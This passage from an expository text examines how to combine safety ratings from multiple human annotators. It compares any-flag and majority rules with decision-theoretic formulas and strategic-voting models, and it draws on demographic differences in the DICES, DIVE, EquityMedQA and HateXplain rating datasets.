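|---|---|
| 0.24 to 5 | Majority |
| 5 to 104 | 2-of-5 |
| 104 to 2,187 | Any-flag |
| Over 2,187 | Label everything unsafe |

With three raters, the majority rule is best up to a ratio of about 12, and the any-flag rule is best from there to 243. A developer who adds two raters and keeps the any-flag rule therefore acts as if missed harms had become much more serious.

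The result changes a great deal if the harm is hard to see. With a detection rate of 30%, a false-flag rate of 5% and the same π, a lone flag from a panel of five justifies an unsafe label once a missed harm is more than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is low because most raters would miss the harm, so their silence is weak evidence that the item is safe. Silence is also weaker evidence when raters share views. In a standard model of correlated votes (the beta-binomial, in which the share of raters who would flag varies smoothly from item to item), a correlation of 0.3 among both safe and unsafe items lowers the ratio for the original five raters from 104 to about 15. The case for acting on a lone flag is therefore stronger than the simple formula suggests, but it still weakens with every rater who stays silent.

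The formula is a special case of an older result about group decisions. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, asked how a decision maker should combine the advice of independent experts who differ in skill. If expert *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, the best rule weights that expert's vote by ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)), the log odds of being right. To label an item, the decision maker adds the weights of the raters who flag it, subtracts the weights of those who don't, and adds two constants, ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of items that are unsafe, and the logarithm of the cost ratio. If the total is positive, the label is "unsafe". The weights come from Nitzan and Paroush's earlier paper, *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman also derived them for the case in which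 both answers are equally likely beforehand.

When all raters have the same accuracy *p*, a lone flag leaves *n* − 2 more votes for "safe" than for "unsafe". The any-flag rule is then right only if the cost ratio exceeds ((1 − π)/π) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻², which is the earlier condition with *s* = *p* and *f* = 1 − *p*. If raters are right 80% of the time and π is still 0.1, the ratio must exceed 36 with three raters and 576 with five. Nitzan and Paroush assume that an expert is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, but safety raters often aren't. Those in the table at the start of this section pass 95% of safe items but notice only 30% of the harms, so the version with separate rates *s* and *f* suits them better.

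The theorem also describes when one rater should outvote several. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, while five raters who are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03. If unsafe items are as common as safe ones and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the better rater's label should prevail over the other five, whether it is "safe" or "unsafe". The any-flag rule instead lets every rater, whatever their skill, decide the label alone, but only by flagging. Differences in skill alone cannot justify this, although it can be justified when missing unsafe content does more harm than flagging safe content.

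A rule that only counts flags loses no information if the raters are equally skilled, independent and honest. *When Consensus Acquits* sets out this standard result and then drops the assumption of honesty. If somebody may have captured the judges, a unanimous vote is weak evidence, and the best rule may convict on a split vote and acquit on a unanimous one.

### Whether raters would change their votes

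The calculations above also assume that raters flag what they see, whatever the rule, but jurors might vote differently depending on the rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who want the right verdict and know that conviction requires a unanimous vote. Such a juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict, in which case the defendant is probably guilty. The juror therefore has a reason to vote for conviction even when their own impression points to innocence. When jurors reason like this, a unanimity rule meant to protect the innocent can produce many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals.

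The any-flag rule requires unanimity for the label "safe", so the same argument applies with the two outcomes swapped. One rater's flag changes the label only if nobody else flags the item. Suppose a rater in a panel of five thinks the tea answer is harmful, knows the rule and wants the right label. The flag will matter only if the other four saw nothing wrong, in which case the earlier rates give the answer about a 1% chance of being unsafe. Unless missing a harm is more than 104 times as bad as a false alarm, the rater should not flag it. The developer's own calculation is the same, so raters who share the developer's priorities have a reason to withhold flags exactly when the any-flag rule is too strict for those priorities.

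Raters would not all stop flagging, because the absence of a flag would then carry no information and flagging would be worthwhile again. If a missed harm is as bad as 20 false alarms, then in equilibrium each rater reports about 76% of the harms they think they see.

| Five raters, *s* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1 | Harms missed | Safe items labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag, honest raters | 0.2% | 41% |
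| Any-flag, strategic raters | 2.2% | 33% |
| 2-of-5, honest raters | 3.1% | 8% |

When raters strategically stay silent, they offset part of the rule's excess strictness, but nine times as many harms are missed. The 2-of-5 rule does much better at this cost ratio and gives raters no reason to misreport.

Ten years earlier, Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic members and concluded that they would still vote honestly, provided that members approve at least half of the good projects and at most half of the bad ones. But they compared honest voting only with voting the opposite of what one believes. They left out members who ignore their own impression and always vote the same way, which is the behaviour that makes honest voting fail in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

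Some people do vote like this in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each one private information about the right answer. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) answered Feddersen and Pesendorfer with a defence of unanimity based on mistrials and communication among jurors. Labelling projects have something similar when they send split items to a second review or let raters talk before they vote.

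Annotators are less likely than jurors to reason strategically. They would have to know the aggregation rule, have some idea of how reliable the other raters are, and care more about the final label than about answering the question on the screen. Someone paid to label hundreds of items a day may do none of these things. Hiding the other raters' answers, as AEGIS2.0 did, would not prevent strategic reasoning, because a rater who knows the rule can still reason from a guess about the others.

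Simpler reactions seem more plausible. A rater who learns that one flag settles the label might hold back doubtful flags because they fear being the only one to object. A rater who wants a certain kind of content removed might flag it more freely because nobody can overrule the flag. Either reaction would change *s* and *f*, so rates measured under a majority rule might not hold after a switch to the any-flag rule. A developer could test for this by telling half of the raters which rule applies and comparing how often the two halves flag the same items.

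## How demographic groups differ in what they flag

The formulas above use the same detection rate and false-flag rate for every rater. Real raters differ, and some of the differences correlate with gender, age and ethnicity. An any-flag label can therefore depend on who is on the panel as well as how many raters it has. Google researchers built the DICES dataset to measure such differences for chatbot conversations, and later built a similar dataset, DIVE, for AI-generated images.

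### The DICES panels

Aroyo and colleagues drew both sets of conversations from a pool of about 8,000 attempts to provoke a chatbot, none longer than five turns.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123, of which 104 kept |
| Who judged what | Each rater judged part of the set | Every rater judged every conversation |
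| Groups the design covers | Country, gender | Ethnicity, age, gender |

The plan for DICES-350 was to have equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, combining three age groups (Gen Z, millennials, and Generation X or older) with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). The final panel was less even. After the researchers dropped 19 people for low-quality work, it had 104 raters, of whom 57 were women, 47 were men and 49 were Gen Z. There were 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino and 21 Asian raters, plus 13 multiracial raters, a group the plan had not included.

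Every rater in DICES-350 judged every conversation, so no group could have flagged more just because it got worse conversations, as could happen in DICES-990.

Of the 36,400 overall verdicts in DICES-350, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". That is about 34 flags for the average conversation, so an any-flag rule applied to the whole panel would probably label nearly everything unsafe. The rate is high partly because the researchers took half of the conversations from those already labelled "unsafe", and because about 22% concern race and 14% politics.

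Each expert label in DICES-350 came from one specialist, and a pool of five checked it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. On 30%, or about 105 conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on the other 4% it was the reverse. A diverse crowd is thus not necessarily stricter than a few specialists, at least when a majority decides. A lower threshold would have moved some of those 105 conversations to "unsafe", but the published totals don't show how many flags each one received.

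### A conversation that splits the groups

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, give an example from DICES. A user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 96 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 safe. The share who called it unsafe was 36% among White raters and 70% among Black raters.

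Those percentages correspond to 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters. The other 36 flags must have come from the 56 Asian, Latino and multiracial raters, so at least 64% of them flagged the reply too. The White raters were the unusual group here. But the groups are small, and sampling error puts the gap between White and Black raters anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers also picked this conversation to illustrate a gap, so it is unlikely to be typical.

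Suppose a developer had asked only five people. If they came from a population that flags the reply as often as the White raters did, a majority would flag it 25% of the time, compared with 83% for a population that flags it as often as the Black raters did. Under the any-flag rule, the reply would be labelled unsafe 89% of the time with the first population and over 99% with the second, so for this reply the rule almost removes the effect of whom the developer asks.

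On items that few people flag, the any-flag rule produces larger differences between groups than the majority rule does. Suppose 4% of one group and 20% of another would flag an item. The majority rule labels it unsafe at most 6% of the time, whichever group rates it. The any-flag rule labels it unsafe 18% of the time when the first group rates it and 67% of the time when the second does.

### What a multilevel model adds

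Pooling all the conversations gives a better picture of a group than one example can, but one unusual rater can still distort it. The 25 White raters in DICES-350 supplied 8,750 verdicts. If one of them flagged everything, the group's rate would rise by nearly three percentage points. Anyone who treated the verdicts as independent could mistake that person's habits for a pattern among White raters.

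A multilevel model deals with this by giving every rater and every conversation a term of its own. Homan and colleagues fitted several such models to 101,286 verdicts from both DICES sets. In these models, each verdict depends on a hidden score:

hidden score = group effects + this rater's tendency + this conversation's tendency + random error

In the main model, a score below about 1.11 gives a verdict of "safe", a score between 1.11 and 1.36 gives "unsure", and a higher score gives "unsafe". The group effects describe what members of a group have in common after other terms account for how strict each rater is and how provocative each conversation is. An intersectional model adds terms for combinations of demographic traits, so the difference between women and men can vary by ethnic group.

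DICES-990 came from two rounds of data collection and DICES-350 from a third round. The table converts the published estimates into percentages. Each percentage is the chance that a college-educated rater of average age, otherwise typical of the group, calls a typical first-round conversation unsafe.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 12% |
| South Asian | 13% | 33% |
| East Asian | 9% | 3% |

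If the separate effects of ethnicity and gender were added together, the figure would be 18% for South Asian women and 12% for East Asian women. The interaction between ethnicity and gender accounts for the rest.

Homan and colleagues call both of these effects strong, but the evidence is weaker for South Asian women. For East Asian women, the combination term is −0.78, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from −1.46 to −0.13. For South Asian women, it is 0.50, with an interval from −0.07 to 1.08, which includes zero, meaning no effect. Nearly all the South Asian raters also lived in India, so the category mixes ethnicity with country.

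The gap in flagging between Black and White raters depends on which raters and which conversations are compared. Among men, Black raters were an estimated 0.19 below White raters on the hidden scale in the first round, about 0.53 above them in the second and about 0.34 above them in the third. The third round used different conversations, and DICES-990 had only 11 Black raters in all, so a few individuals could have changed the earlier figures considerably.

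Age has a clearer effect. For the White men in the table, the estimates imply about 16% for Gen Z and 6% for Generation X or older. (One sentence in the paper's results says the opposite, but its table, plot and discussion all have younger raters flagging more.)

The most striking claim is that Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe. But only ten Indigenous raters took part, across all levels of education, and the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. The result is compatible with this group reporting content slightly less often than White raters or many times more often. It is a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but not yet a finding to base design decisions on.

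### Noticing a harm, rating it and deciding to flag it

One group may flag more than another because its members notice harms that others miss, because they consider the same harms more severe, or because they flag at a lower level of severity. Suppose the tea in the cough example contains liquorice, which can raise blood pressure. A rater with high blood pressure may know this when the other four don't. Two raters may know it but disagree about whether the risk is serious. Or they may agree that the risk is slight, but only one of them flags slight risks.

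The flags look the same in every case and the any-flag rule treats them the same way, but the remedies differ. Clearer guidelines can bring two raters' thresholds together, but a rater won't learn about liquorice from them unless their author already knew about it.

A positive group effect in the multilevel model could mean that a group perceives content as more severe or that it has a lower threshold for flagging. The model cannot separate the two, because raising a group's hidden scores by 0.5 produces the same predictions as lowering its thresholds by 0.5. Homan and colleagues make some progress by including expert ratings of how harmful each conversation was. They report that raters of every ethnic group responded to the degree of harm, and that Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to it. A lower threshold alone would raise a group's estimated scores by the same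 amount at every level of harm, so a steeper response suggests that its members perceive severity differently.

Differences in what raters notice are even harder to identify from verdicts alone. Homan and colleagues mention dog whistles, racist messages in innocent-looking words, which a rater without the relevant experience may read as harmless. But they also report that the conversations on which South Asian women differed most from other raters include some for which these women may have lacked cultural context. Unfamiliarity may therefore also lead raters to flag content.

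### DIVE and AI-generated images

Scores on a scale give more information than flags. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected such scores for the 1,000 images in the DIVE dataset, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The images come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmless-sounding prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The set has 450 images tagged for bias, 300 for sexually explicit content and 250 for violence.

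The researchers divided people into 30 groups by combining two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each combination through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each of the 637 raters in the main analysis judged about 50 images, so every image received roughly 32 ratings from people in 20 to 30 of the combinations. Raters scored each image twice on a scale from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"), once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

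| Raters | Average harm to the rater | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The same averages appear in an earlier paper, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

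The differences are real but modest. Rastogi and colleagues estimate a 57% chance that a Black rater gives a higher score for personal harm than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for Gen Z compared with Gen X. The generational difference is statistically significant in a sample this large but too small to matter in practice. Age did matter in DICES, so its effect seems to depend on the material or on how researchers recruited the raters.

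The two questions also help distinguish raters who don't notice a harm from those who aren't bothered by it. The gap in average scores between Black and White raters is 0.43 for personal harm and 0.20 for harm to others. Between women and men, it falls from 0.23 to 0.09. White raters and men apparently recognised that some images would harm other people even when they weren't bothered by those images. If so, a good part of the gap comes from who feels affected rather than who can see the problem, and a developer could shrink it by asking about harm to others instead of personal harm.

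To see whether these gaps would change actual labels, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels. For each image they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and counted a panel as flagging the image if the panel's average score exceeded a threshold. They did this 100 times and counted the images that one panel flagged and the other passed in at least half of the runs. Panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that the remaining raters passed, about 5% or 6% of the 450. Panels of White raters missed 17 bias images that the others flagged. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men passed. The simulations averaged scores, so they don't show how often the groups would differ under an any-flag rule.

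Experts were stricter than the crowd in DICES, but the opposite was true in DIVE. Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2024 that 25% of DIVE's images were rated safe by most experts but unsafe by the diverse raters. Many of these images concerned bias. The researchers don't explain the difference, though they point out that images can be more ambiguous than text.

The selection of images probably explains some of the 25%. The contest's policy-trained raters had already judged every image, and the researchers gave priority to images that split those raters or on which they disagreed with the person who had submitted the image as unsafe. A majority of the policy raters had called about 53% of the contest's entries unsafe, but only 24% of the images that went into DIVE. Because the experts had passed so many of the images in DIVE, a diverse crowd had many chances to find something they had let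 through. The 25% therefore does not estimate how often experts miss harms in general.

### Measuring responsiveness to severity

A rater who gives high scores may be sensitive to severity or may just prefer high numbers. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) propose two measures of how closely scores follow severity. Both compare the scores with a reference label of safe or unsafe for each item.

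Monotonic precision area measures whether each step up the scale makes an item more likely to be unsafe. Let Precision(*s*) be the share of unsafe items among those to which the rater gave exactly the score *s*. For each score, the calculation adds up

Y(*s*) = Σ [Precision(*s*) − highest precision at any score from 0 to *i*], summed over *i* from 0 to *s* − 1

It then adds up these values over all scores and divides by the largest total the scale allows. A score reduces the total if a lower score has higher precision.

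Weighted recall area measures how well the rater separates unsafe items from safe ones. It is the sum, over all scores *s*, of the share of unsafe items that received exactly *s* multiplied by the share of safe items that received less than *s*. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures.

Suppose Ana and Ben each score twelve images from 0 to 2, and the reference calls six of them unsafe.

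| Score | Ana's images | Ben's images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, none unsafe | 4, none unsafe |
| 1 | 4, of which 2 unsafe | 4, all unsafe |
| 2 | 4, all unsafe | 4, of which 2 unsafe |
| Monotonic precision area | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weighted recall area | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Ana's precision rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Her score of 1 contributes 0.5, and her score of 2 contributes 1 for the gain over score 0 plus 0.5 for the gain over the best precision so far. Her total is 2, the maximum for a three-point scale. Ben's score of 1 contributes 1. His score of 2 gains 0.5 over score 0 but loses 0.5 against the best precision so far, so it adds nothing and his total is 1, half the maximum. The second measure uses the 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of one unsafe and one safe image. Ana scores the unsafe image higher in 32 of them and Ben in 24.

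If any score above 0 counts as a flag, Ana and Ben both flag all six unsafe images and two safe ones. They would look like equally good raters in a dataset that records only flags.

Mishra and colleagues used simulations to connect the two measures to thresholds and severity. When simulated raters lowered some of their scores, as people who are slow to call things harmful might, the weighted recall area fell but the monotonic precision area hardly changed. When raters gave severe items random scores above 0 and everything else a 0, the monotonic precision area fell but the weighted recall area stayed high. The monotonic precision area also falls when a rater uses only the ends of the scale, so neither measure completely isolates perception.

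They then applied the measures to DIVE, representing each group by its most common score for each image. The results by ethnicity, measured against the expert label, are below, with monotonic precision area first and weighted recall area second.

| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 / 0.64 | 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.48 |
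| South Asian | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.52 |
| East Asian | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.51 |
| Latino | 0.34 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

How closely raters' scores follow the expert labels depends more on the type of violation than on the demographic group. In every group, higher scores are a much weaker guide to the expert label on bias than on sexual content. The most notable group difference is the lower monotonic precision of Latino raters on sexual content. They separate safe from unsafe images nearly as well as the others, but their scores follow the experts' view of severity less closely. Women and men hardly differ. Generation X has the highest monotonic precision of the age groups on sexual content (0.52) and on bias (0.29).

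The scores for Latino, Black and White raters are too close to support Mishra and colleagues' further claim that Latino and Black raters respond most to the severity of bias, perhaps because the experts' guidelines reflect these groups' experience of stereotypes. On the harmonic mean of the two measures, Latino raters score 0.304, Black raters 0.296 and White raters 0.294, with confidence intervals of up to 0.01 either way.

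Which group looks least responsive depends on the reference. The Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision against the expert label, but the groups of Black raters came last on both measures when the researchers used the rest of the crowd as the reference instead. Mishra and colleagues warn against using low responsiveness to exclude groups because it means disagreement with a particular reference. In aggregation, a crowd's majority can therefore outvote Black raters on images where the experts would have sided with them.

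### How much a group says about a rater

Members of the same group disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with outsiders. Mishra and colleagues report that Black raters in DIVE agree with each other at 0.26 and with everyone else at 0.23, on a scale that, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The figures are 0.27 and 0.25 for White raters, and 0.23 and 0.24 for East Asian raters. Putting one Black rater on a panel of five therefore does not reliably add a view typical of Black raters, because their views vary so much.

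Narrower groups are sometimes more cohesive. Rastogi and colleagues divide agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio is 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, but 1.39 for Gen Z Black raters, 1.30 for millennial Black raters and 1.06 for Generation X Black raters. A panel balanced only by ethnicity could miss these differences. But balancing every combination of gender, age and ethnicity in DIVE's categories takes at least 30 people, far more than a typical panel has.

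In Homan and colleagues' analysis of the DICES data, a model with terms only for the rater and the conversation accounts for about 59% of the variation in verdicts, and adding demographics raises this to 60%. A developer who knows a rater's past verdicts therefore learns little more from the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. This doesn't make demographics irrelevant, because the rater terms already absorb whatever group membership contributes.

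The demographic categories are coarse. DIVE's "East Asian" group includes people who registered as Middle Eastern, and its "South Asian" group includes Southeast Asians. All of DIVE's raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so its South Asian group also differs from the one in DICES, which is mostly Indian. Both projects recruited raters by only a few characteristics, and others may matter as much. Mishra and colleagues applied their measures to 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity and found lower monotonic precision, relative to the rest of the crowd, among raters who consider religion important and among LGBTQ+ raters. A panel balanced by age, gender and ethnicity could still have no one from either group.

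In both datasets, demographics serve as a proxy for experience, which is harder to measure. The researchers want to capture something closer to whether a rater has faced racist abuse, or grew up knowing what a lynching tree was. DIVE's raters could explain their scores, but they left comments with only 8.4% of their ratings, according to Rastogi and colleagues in 2024. In those comments, White women often justified a score by the harm an image might do to other people. A flag from a member of one group may therefore reflect concern for another group, and the rater's demographic details don't show whether it does.

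## When a lone flag is a missed harm and when it is an error

When only one rater flags an item, that rater may have noticed a harm the others missed, may have a different threshold for what counts as unsafe, or may have made a mistake. Whether the any-flag rule is a good one depends on how common each explanation is and whether a developer can tell them apart.

### A medical falsehood that most experts passed

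When asked about skin thickness, Google's medical language model Med-PaLM 2 generated the claim that Black people have thicker skin than white people and that this makes their skin more resistant to the sun. For *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had five physicians and five health equity experts check the answer for bias. One person in each group flagged it, so a majority vote in either group would have passed it.

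There is good reason to side with the two flaggers. Four physicians had written the question for an earlier study, to test whether language models repeat racial misconceptions about the body, and this answer repeated one. The previous version's answer was that skin thickness has nothing to do with skin colour, so a majority vote would also have hidden that the newer version did worse on this question. If one expert in five would notice such a claim and raters judge independently, a panel of five has a 67% chance of catching it under the any-flag rule and a 6% chance under the majority rule.

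The full study used eleven physicians, nine health equity experts (from fields such as epidemiology and social work, five of them with medical training) and 262 members of the US public. They judged answers to the bias-testing questions in EquityMedQA and to some ordinary medical questions. Raters reported significant bias, minor bias or none for each answer, and either degree of bias counts as a flag. Most answers had one rater per expert group, but a mixed set of 240 had three, which allows a comparison of aggregation rules. The table shows the share of those 240 answers that count as biased.

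| How the ratings are combined | Physicians | Health equity experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.7% | 8.0% | 21.0% |
| Every rating counted separately | 7.8% | 21.7% | 42.9% |
| Any-vote | 20–21% | 45–52% | – |

The any-vote ranges follow from the study's agreement scores. Panels of three physicians split on about 20% of answers and panels of three equity experts on about 45%, and every split includes at least one flag. Given the total number of flags, all three raters could have flagged at most another 1% of answers among physicians and 7% among equity experts. The majority figures may be a little low because they treat "minor" and "significant" as different ratings, and two raters who flagged the same answer could disagree about the degree.

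Pfohl and colleagues report that the any-vote increased both the rate of reported bias and the differences between groups, and that the majority vote reduced them. The gap between physicians and equity experts is about 14 percentage points when every rating counts separately, 6 under the majority vote and at least 24 under the any-vote. In relative terms, though, the gap is wider under the majority vote. Equity experts found bias in nearly five times as many answers as physicians under that rule (19 against 4), but in less than three times as many under the any-vote.

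Experts in the same group rarely flagged the same answers. If each physician had scattered the same number of flags at random, about 22% of answers would have received at least one, and for the equity experts the figure would have been 52%. The actual rates are barely lower. The experts may each have noticed different biases, or many of the flags may have been careless, so the higher any-vote rates do not establish that the rule found that many more biased answers. The skin-thickness answer shows that some lone flags are right, but not that most are.

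The researchers also used single flags in a way that doesn't require most of them to be right. In an earlier round, which used a first version of the questionnaire, 121 of the same 240 answers had a flag from at least one of three physicians. The team read those answers to find out how the model fails, then wrote new test questions based on what they found. They also added an item to the questionnaire because the model sometimes accepted a prejudiced premise in the question. A false alarm in this process takes only a few minutes to read. Comparing any-flag rates across questionnaires can be misleading, since half of the answers had a flag under the first version and about a fifth under the final one.

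### How one careless rater can decide every label

Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters from the smaller DICES set for signs of careless work, such as finishing implausibly fast or giving every conversation the same label. Under a majority rule, one such rater among 123 can change a label only when the others are almost evenly divided. Under the any-flag rule, one rater who flags everything causes all 350 conversations to be labelled unsafe. A rater who marks everything safe has no effect, because a safe rating cannot cancel a flag.

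Small panels do not avoid the problem. A panel of five drawn at random from the original 123 would have included at least one of the 19 about 57% of the time. Some of the 19 may have carelessly marked content as harmless rather than flagging it, so fewer panels may have included a careless flagger.

Experts' ratings need checking too. The physicians in the EquityMedQA study took a median of just over a minute per item, but the fastest rating took three seconds. A single quick rating is little evidence of carelessness, since some answers are obviously fine, but a three-second flag on a long medical answer should be reviewed before the answer is labelled unsafe.

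Quality checks can also remove people who are merely strict. A person who calls all 350 DICES conversations unsafe may have clicked without reading, or may believe that a chatbot should refuse to play along with any of these provocations. Speed helps distinguish the two, but a fast reader with firm views looks much like someone who isn't reading. Under the any-flag rule, removing one strict rater can change hundreds of labels, so a developer should decide the grounds for exclusion before seeing how exclusions would change the labels.

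### Why three raters are too few

Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in the HateXplain dataset "hatespeech", "offensive" or "normal", and highlighted the words that justified the label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies where the crowdworkers disagreed and what happens to classifiers trained on their labels.

Their main result is that 42.6% of the disagreement lies at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. This figure covers only the 950 posts in the test portion on which the three raters were not unanimous, although the abstract presents it as a share of all disagreement in the dataset. On 405 of those posts, raters used only the labels "hatespeech" and "offensive". If the three labels were equally common and raters picked at random, that share would be 25%, so raters seem to disagree at this boundary more often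 than chance would predict.

If "offensive" counts as a flag, all three raters flagged each of these 405 posts, so every aggregation rule gives them the same label and they are not evidence about lone flags in the usual sense. The rules differ only on the other 545, where at least one rater chose "normal" and at least one did not. The 405 matter to a developer who wants to remove hate speech but leave offensive posts alone.

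Muhumuza and colleagues think that raters mostly read these posts correctly but have different thresholds for calling them hateful. To check, they measured the overlap between the words that two raters had highlighted, dividing the number both had marked by the number either had marked. Pairs who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.59, about the same as pairs who chose the same label (0.57). Of the pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of at least 0.5, and some had marked exactly the same words.

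This is decent evidence against inattention but weaker evidence against misreading. A rater who misses the sarcasm in a post, or mistakes a quotation for the writer's own opinion, will highlight the same slur as everyone else. The comparison also doesn't help when one rater flags a post and two call it normal, because those two have no words to mark.

Muhumuza and colleagues concede that, with three raters, a 2–1 split may just mean that one of them misread the post. Three votes are weak evidence for telling such a mistake from sincere disagreement. If nobody really considers the tea answer unsafe, but each rater has a 10% chance of flagging it by mistake, exactly one of three raters will flag it 24% of the time. If instead a third of all raters sincerely consider it unsafe and nobody flags it by mistake, the figure is 44%. A lone flag therefore shifts the odds towards a sincere minority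 by a factor of less than two. Ten flags from thirty raters, the same proportion, would shift them by a factor of about 400.

Even thirty raters would only establish that a minority shares the view, not whether the view is correct. The minority was right about the skin-thickness answer.

### Asking again and checking the rater's record

A simple check for slips is to show the rater the same item again some weeks later, mixed in with others. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of lone flags are slips and half are settled judgements, and that raters repeat 5% of slips and 90% of settled judgements. A repeated flag is then 95% likely to be a settled judgement, and a withdrawn one is 90% likely to have been a slip. A developer would have to measure the real rates by repeating some items that nobody disputes.

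Asking raters to label the same conversation again doesn't work if they remember their first answer and want to look consistent. It also doesn't reveal a lasting misunderstanding of the task, because a rater who thinks the job is to judge the user's message, rather than the chatbot's reply, will flag the same conversation every time.

The rater's treatment of similar items is another clue. A rater who flags the tea answer and most other home remedies is applying some rule, right or wrong. If they flag the tea but pass honey and lemon, they have probably made a mistake. But they may know something about that particular tea, such as that it contains liquorice, and then their flag is the most valuable one on the panel.

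All else being equal, a flag is also weaker evidence that something is unusual about an answer if it comes from someone who flags a lot. In the EquityMedQA study, members of the public aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and those aged 65 or over in 22%. But each member of the public judged only three answers, far too few to show how often any one person flags.

Many annotation projects include control items with known labels and drop raters who get too many wrong. This catches raters who aren't reading the items. But if the "correct" labels came from a majority vote, it also penalises raters for being right when most others were wrong. If the skin-thickness answer had been a control item of this kind, the two experts who flagged it would have failed and the other eight would have passed.

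### Looking for agreement within a group

A flag is unlikely to be a slip if other raters with a similar background flag the same item. In DICES, for example, Black raters gave the lynching-tree reply sixteen flags, which is too many to be misclicks.

The lack of such agreement is much harder to interpret. Both experts who flagged the skin-thickness answer were alone in their group, so a developer who required a second flag from the same group would have dismissed them. The question came from a study that drew on research into false beliefs common among medical students and junior doctors. When a belief is widespread among physicians, the fact that four of them didn't object to it is little evidence that it is true.

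Measures of agreement can also mislead. Pfohl and colleagues report that the physicians' agreement on the 240 answers was 0.74 by Randolph's kappa but 0.09 by Krippendorff's alpha. Pairs of physicians agreed on 87% of answers, and both measures, like Fleiss' kappa, correct for the agreement expected by chance. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50% because there are two options. Krippendorff's alpha calculates it from how often raters chose each option. Because 92% of the ratings were "no bias", chance agreement by that method is about 86%.

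The physicians agreed that most answers were fine, but they hardly agreed at all about which ones were not. The equity experts did little better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, and the public scored 0.02. A developer who saw only the agreement score of 0.74 might wrongly treat a lone flagger as someone departing from a firm consensus.

### Asking for reasons

When a rater gives a written reason for a flag, a developer can check it. For example, "Black skin is not thicker than white skin" is a medical claim that the developer can look up, however many raters flagged the content.

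In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments that raters left while judging the 1,000 images in DIVE. Some comments show that raters misunderstood the task. Raters were told to concentrate on the image, but many also judged the prompt, and some wrote that the prompt was racist and the picture was not. In another 168 comments, raters were confused about what the picture showed or what the prompt meant.

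Other comments are harder to classify. Image generators often distort faces, which developers regard as a quality flaw rather than a safety one. Some raters found the distortions disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Whether that interpretation is an error depends on what the label is for. The rater misidentified a technical fault, but a user might react to the picture the same way.

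One image was supposed to show a sleeping man covered in red paint. Most raters ticked "violent", and their comments show that at least some knew about the paint but flagged the image because other people would see blood. Without the comments, a developer who compared the flags with the prompt could have concluded that all these raters had misread the image.

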